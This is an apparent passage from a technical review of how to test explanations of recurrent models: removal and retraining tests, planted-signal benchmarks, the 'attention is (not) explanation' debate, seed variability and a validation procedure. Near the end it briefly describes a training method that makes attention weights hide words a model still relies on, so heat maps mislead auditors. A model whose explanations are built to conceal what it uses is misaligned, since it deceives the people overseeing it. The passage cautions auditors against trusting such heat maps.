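More realistic replacement values reduce the problem. Yeo and colleagues tried deleting a measurement, replacing it with the variable's median in the training data, and replacing it with the patient's nearest value in time. They prefer the nearest value as the most realistic, but a day-long fever would still show in the replaced values, as it would with a local average. In a forecasting study, Zheng and colleagues reset removed values to the usual pattern for that time of day. Their model also uses this pattern in place of inputs it ignores, so the choice suits their model better than the competing methods.

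### Retraining after removal

Another solution is to train a new model on the altered data, a method often called remove and retrain. Researchers remove the top-ranked steps from every training and test sequence, train the same kind of model from scratch, and compare its accuracy with that of models trained after random removal. Because the new model is trained on sequences with gaps, a drop in accuracy has to come from missing information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

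Wang and colleagues tested GARLIC, the intensive-care model, in this way. Retraining can also change the conclusion about a method. In the audit of the lung-scan model, hidden attention clearly outperformed the gate before Parveen and Zia retrained the model, but not clearly afterward.

This test takes a lot of computing time, because comparing four rankings at five levels of removal, with five random seeds each, requires 100 training runs. That might take an afternoon for a small GRU, but it is infeasible for a large language model.

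A less obvious drawback of retraining is that the new model can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. Suppose a heart rate and a pulse reading carry the same information and the original model used only the heart rate. An explanation that ranks the heart rate first is correct, but a model retrained without it will switch to the pulse and perform just as well. The test would then count a faithful explanation as a failure. Retraining measures whether the ranking finds information that the data do not contain elsewhere, which is closer to a property of the data than of the model.

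The positions of the removed steps can also reveal the class. Suppose an explanation of the Chinatown model always selected hours 4 to 7 for one class and hours 0 to 3 for the other. After removal, the new model could tell the classes apart by the position of the zeros, without using any pedestrian counts. Its accuracy would stay high, and the selected hours would seem unimportant. Removing the same steps from every sequence avoids this problem. That suits global weights, but it ignores the differences between sequences that per-sequence weights are meant to capture.

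### Planting the answer

The remaining option is to build a task where the important steps are known in advance. The subtraction task is one example, and the addition task is an easier one. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs on each and kept only those with almost no error, which had almost certainly learned the rule. The first two columns of the table show the average share of credit that each method gave to the two correct steps.

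The last column comes from a removal test on a different model, a bidirectional LSTM that rates film reviews. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three top-ranked words from each sentence the model had classified correctly and measured how much accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and a version of occlusion based on probabilities scores 100.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Deleting words |
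|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | 92 |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 99.95% | 99.3% | 97 |

(Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's state into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else.)

The two kinds of test rank the methods differently. Occlusion and contextual decomposition did very well on word deletion and failed at subtraction, while gradient times input did the reverse. Occlusion's high score on word deletion is expected, because it ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test performs. Addition was too easy to separate the methods, since a model can add two numbers without tracking which came first. Subtraction requires an LSTM to use its gates to keep track of the order. Only gradient times input and the version of relevance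 propagation that gives gates no credit passed both arithmetic tasks. On this evidence, they are the safest choices for a recurrent model, though the LSTM in the arithmetic tests had one hidden unit and was much simpler than one used on hospital records.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues took the idea much further in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They planted signals at known times and in known variables of artificial series, trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks on them, and measured whether a range of explanation methods found the signals. For all types of network, the methods generally did not find the signals reliably in individual series, mainly because they mixed up time and variables. The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores each time step and then the variables within it, and it improved the results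 substantially. It also beat integrated gradients on real data, for all five models in the clinical comparison by Yeo and colleagues, including HyMaTE (0.062 against 0.049).

If the goal is one number per time step, the confusion between time and variables is a reason to score each step as a whole instead of averaging the scores of its individual measurements.

The August 2026 benchmark of mask methods also used planted signals, but it tested only Transformers. For recurrent models, the evidence from planted signals is older and less consistent. For example, results for Dynamask on a GRU conflict.

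A planted answer describes the rule that generated the data, but the model may have learned a different rule. In a task with two signatures, one for each class, a network can detect only the first signature and output the second class whenever it is absent. A faithful explanation would then highlight nothing in sequences of the second class, and the benchmark would mark it as wrong. High accuracy does not rule this out. Deleting the second signature from a sequence tests for it. If the network still gives the right answer, it was not using that signature, and the planted answer is wrong for that network.

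## Testing whether other weights would have done as well

A removal test shows whether the output depends on the time steps with high weights, but not whether quite different weights would have produced the same output. If they would, the heat map is one of many possible heat maps for that output, and it is unclear what it explains.

### How much freedom the weights have

In the toy model with hidden states 4, 2 and 3, the attention weights 0.59, 0.13 and 0.28 gave a weighted sum of 3.46. The weights 0.46, 0 and 0.54 give the same sum but move the largest weight from step 1 to step 3. This is possible because the three weights have to meet only two conditions, which are that they sum to one and give the same result. With two classes and a film review of 179 words, 179 weights still have to meet only two conditions, so another solution almost always exists.

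Fixed readout weights have less freedom because the same weights must work for every sequence. Suppose a model has one training sequence, with activations 4, 2 and 3, and its score should be 3. The readout weights (0, 0, 1) and (0.75, 0, 0) both achieve this. On a second sequence, with activations 1, 1 and 5, they give scores of 5 and 0.75, so at most one of them can be correct for both sequences. The concern with readout weights is therefore that a dataset may have too few sequences to determine them.

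Rock, with its 20 training sequences, is such a dataset. If the hidden states stayed fixed and training used plain gradient descent, the weights of a class could move in at most 20 independent directions, one for each sequence. In every other direction they would keep their random starting values. Barberan and colleagues also train the hidden states and use Adam, so trained and untrained directions separate less cleanly in their models, but part of a weight curve may still come from the random starting values. Softmax adds some freedom too, because it cancels any shift that all the classes share.

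Both kinds of weights raise the same worry, that a second training run on the same data from a different random start may reach the same accuracy with different weights.

### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known case that attention weights fail this kind of test. They added attention to bidirectional LSTMs and trained them to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained models without recurrence, in which each hidden state depends on a single word.

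They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures. One was the size of the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, and the other was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures how far the output probabilities move. The table shows the average agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Where two values appear, there is one for each class.

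| Task | Gradients, recurrent model | Gradients, no recurrence | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

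On IMDB, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Without recurrence, the share is more than four-fifths.

Part of that contrast follows from the architectures. Without recurrence, and with attention held fixed, the gradient for word t is α(t) times a factor that depends on how the model processes that one word. In the recurrent model, the gradient for word t is a sum over all the states the word affects, each with its own attention weight, so α(t) is only one of the weights involved. The low agreement is therefore good evidence that weights on hidden states can't be read as weights on the words at the same positions, but not that they misdescribe how the readout uses the states.

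Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order could lower τ. They reply that this noise should also have lowered τ between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than τ between attention and either measure. They also accept that neither measure is the ground truth about the model, and that attention might still agree with them about the few most important words.

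Their next test kept the hidden states and shuffled the attention weights among them, 100 times for each text. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when a single word had a very high weight.

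Finally, they searched for "adversarial" weights for each text, which differ as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when two sets put weight on none of the same words. For many texts in every dataset, the search got close to the maximum. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

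The shuffling result is the more damaging of the two. With nearly 180 weights and two conditions, a deliberate search for other weights should usually succeed, even if the output depends on the weights. A random shuffle isn't chosen to preserve the output, so if most shuffles leave it unchanged, the hidden states must be so alike that the weights hardly matter for that text. Tutek and Šnajder later found this in single-word predictions.

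The diabetes task was an exception, as it was in Tutek and Šnajder's tests. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling greatly changed the output and the search found only similar weights.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but they object to the tests with shuffled and adversarial weights.

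They argue that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because a trained component computes them from the hidden states and the other parts learned alongside it. In the toy model, the scoring rule tanh(h − 3) always gives a larger state more weight, so it cannot produce the weights 0.46, 0 and 0.54 for the states 4, 2 and 3. A different rule might, but it would also have to produce suitable weights for every other sequence. Jain and Wallace searched for weights separately for each text, so they showed that other weights exist but not that any trained model would compute them.

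Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding other weights that give the same answer does not make the first explanation false. The model still computed one particular set of weights, even if its readout would have given the same answer with others.

They then proposed four tests, using the same LSTM design and six of the same classification tasks.

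**Equal weights.** They retrained each model with the attention weights frozen at 1/T. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST, single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the two news tasks from the other tests. That removes some of the evidence against attention, since shuffling the weights should make little difference where attention contributes nothing. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, though, because they kept SST, where attention raised the score by 0.009, and dropped Newsgroups, where it raised the score by 0.008.

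The test shows only that a different model can manage without attention. A model that did learn attention may still depend on it. Shuffling the attention weights inside the trained model checks this directly, so it is best to run both tests.

"Attention is not not Explanation" measures how much attention weights vary across eight models that differ only in their random seed. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. For patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal from the change of seed alone, so the very different adversarial weights for those patients are less impressive than they look.

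**A simple model guided by the weights.** They trained a small network that reads each word without access to its neighbours, and combined its outputs using weights from another source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The small network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
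| An adversarial LSTM's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the small network scored higher with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights are clearly higher for words that are informative on their own. But the LSTM had processed the whole text before it computed them. If it classified a mixed review as positive, it could put its weight on the positive words and so pass its prediction to the small network. Even if the weights did not leak the prediction, a good score would show only that they select useful words, not that the LSTM used those words.

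**A trained adversary.** The last row of that table comes from the fourth test, which meets the objection about free-standing weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention, by minimising

difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention weights,

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Such models exist. On IMDB, one had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original. With a larger λ, the divergence reached 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. The diabetes model was harder to manipulate, and its F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

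For the same divergence, these models changed the predictions considerably more than the text-by-text search had, so Wiegreffe and Pinter say the search exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. They also concede that most of their own results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They think this should make people cautious about looking to attention weights for the one true, faithful account of a model. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations and partial insight into the model.

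Together, two of the IMDB results are worse for attention than the paper suggests. The adversarial model had an F1 of 0.905, but the small network guided by its weights reached only 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with equal weights. The adversarial model classified reviews as well as the original while attending to positions whose words were little use on their own, so its hidden states must have carried evidence there from other positions. Its heat map would mislead anyone who wanted to know which words mattered, and its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Ordinary training did not produce such a model here, but the design allows it.

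### What is still in dispute

One later result favours attention, as long as the claim is about hidden states. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped the most attended state from every text, then the second most attended, and so on. They estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which measures how much knowing the state reveals about the prediction. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, ranking the groups by attention gave nearly the same order as ranking them by mutual information, with an average weighted τ of 0.92. Scaled dot-product attention, the form used in transformers, averaged only 0.45 across the different networks.

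Wen and colleagues also found that the match comes from the attention layer. It was as good as before or better when they froze the hidden states and retrained only the attention, but it got worse on all eleven datasets when they froze the attention and retrained the rest. Attention was a poor guide where its weights were nearly equal, which is a reason not to interpret small differences in a heat map.

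But adversarial models did almost as well on this measure, with τ only 0.02 to 0.09 lower, so two models can pass with very different heat maps for the same review. The measure shows that attention finds informative states on average over a dataset, but it cannot show that the heat map for one text is right. Wen and colleagues say that linking the weights to the inputs needs further work.

Weights can also be made deliberately misleading. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method by Pruthi and colleagues that lowers the weight on chosen words while the model still relies on them. A heat map from someone with an interest in the result is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a forbidden input. Bastings and Filippova also note that using equal weights harms translation much more than text classification, so the results from 2019 may not hold where attention is essential.

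Recent papers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes a consensus that attention maps give at least one explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also treats attention as an explanation, but checks its maps by removing the sentences that received the most attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) considers raw weights insufficient evidence of causal importance, and presents the 2019 results as a reason to change parts of the attention mechanism and observe the effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) calls the question contested and takes this approach with language models, moving 16 to 24% of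 the attention and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. The experimental results are fairly consistent. In recurrent text classifiers, attention weights give some information about which hidden states the readout uses, but much less about which words mattered. On some tasks they give almost no information about either, because equal weights would work about as well.

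### How much weights vary between runs

Attention weights can change with the random seed alone, without an adversary. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019), ten copies of each model were trained with different seeds but were otherwise identical. On average, about 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between copies. In one example, two copies classified a sentence correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Recurrent models were somewhat less stable than convolutional ones. Attention was least stable on the diabetes notes and some of the most stable on SST, in line with the eight-seed test. *SEAT* (2022) also found ordinary attention unstable across seeds.

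Gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction, varied between seeds in much the same way as attention did. This suggests that the copies had learned to use different words, and that the variation did not come from attention alone. If so, two different maps can each be faithful to its own model, but neither describes the task in general.

Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation between runs by averaging the model's parameters over all training steps and starting each new pass through the data from that average. For the LSTM on IMDB, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 1.34 to 0.32 percentage points, and attention also became more consistent. More consistent attention weights are not necessarily more faithful, because the averaging may lead every run to the same one of several equally good solutions.

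Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of this variation. They trained pools of 100 models, changing only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the random dropout of units, or all of these at once. They compared the top-ranked features of models that were about equally accurate and predicted the same class. On tabular data, these features generally overlapped least when the initial weights changed. On images, the source of variation made less difference. None of the networks was recurrent, but the design would be easy to apply to recurrent ones.

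Methods that sample, such as TimeSHAP, add variation to what training already causes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources by changing the model's seed while keeping the explainer's fixed, and then the reverse. The model usually caused more of the disagreement on smaller datasets, and the explainer caused more on larger ones. Attention and readout weights involve no sampling, so any variation in them comes from training.

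### Three starts for one readout

Barberan and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on InsectWingbeat, a dataset from the UCR archive. They trained a NeuroView GRU with orthogonal, identity and normally distributed initialisations of the matrix that carries the hidden state from one step to the next, then plotted the average readout weights for one class. The orthogonal and identity initialisations gave curves much like that of the default initialisation. The normal initialisation put more weight on different steps, and its weights lay roughly between 0 and 0.025, while the other curves also had clearly negative stretches.

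The interpretation depends on how accurate the models were, which the paper describes inconsistently. Barberan and colleagues write of "similar performance" in the caption, but in the text they write that the curve can explain why the performance is "bad". They give no accuracy for any of the three starts. The NeuroView GRU usually scores about 64% on this dataset. If the normal start also reached 64%, equally good models had different curves, and no single curve shows which steps matter for the class. If it scored far less, the odd curve belongs to a model that failed to learn, and is little evidence about the others.

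The experiment also appears to include one run for each start. Two runs with the same kind of start might have differed just as much.

The paper's accuracy tables do allow a test against equal weights, since the average readout weights every time step equally. On InsectWingbeat, the best GRU with an average readout scored 46.4% and the best NeuroView GRU scored 64.5%, so separate weights helped. On Chinatown, the average readout scored 98.3% and the NeuroView GRU 97.1%. Barberan and colleagues take the curves in their main example from Chinatown, where a GRU did at least as well with equal weights.

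### A procedure

1. **Train several seeds.** Train at least ten models, letting the initial weights, data order and any dropout all vary. Keep those whose validation accuracy is within a margin chosen in advance, such as one percentage point of the best.
2. **Compare the rankings.** For attention, take pairs of models that predict the same class for a sequence, and compute the share of their top k steps that they have in common. For readout weights, first subtract the average over classes, then compare the curves. Two unrelated maps that each mark 10 of 50 steps share two on average. Smooth curves can match better than that by luck, so shift one of them along the time axis by random amounts to see how large a lucky match can be.
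3. **Compare with equal weights.** Train the same number of models with attention frozen at 1/T, or with an average readout in place of separate weights. Compare the difference in accuracy with the spread across seeds. For attention, also shuffle the weights inside the trained models and record how far the output moves.
4. **Retrain on shuffled labels.** Give the training sequences random labels and train a few more models. This shows how much of the pattern comes from the design, the padding or the shape of the signal. The gates of the lung-scan model looked the same after this treatment.
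5. **Exchange the maps.** If two equally accurate models have different maps, remove the steps that each map ranks highest from both models. If each model suffers more from losing its own top steps, the two really do rely on different evidence. If it makes no difference whose steps are removed, the maps differ for some other reason.
6. **Report the spread.** For every step, give the range of its weight and the share of runs in which it was among the top k. An average curve alone can look smooth and definite even if no single model resembles it.

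Training the real, equal-weight and shuffled-label models ten times each takes 30 runs, which is manageable for a small GRU. The results below are reasons to discard the weights, entirely or for a particular purpose.

| Result | What to discard |
|---|---|
| Equal weights are as accurate, within the spread across seeds, and shuffling the trained weights barely moves the output | The attention weights as an explanation of any kind |
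| An average readout is as accurate as separate weights | The claim that the task needs some steps weighted more than others |
| Maps from shuffled labels resemble the real maps as closely as the real maps resemble each other | The claim that the map shows evidence for a class |
| Equally accurate models share no more top steps than chance would give | Any claim about the task or a class in general |
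| A model loses no more from removing its own top steps than from removing another model's | The map as an account of that particular model |

Most real results will fall between full agreement and chance. In that case, only the steps that rank highly in nearly every run support a general claim. A step that ranks highly in half the runs may still matter to the model in use, but showing that requires removing the step from that model.
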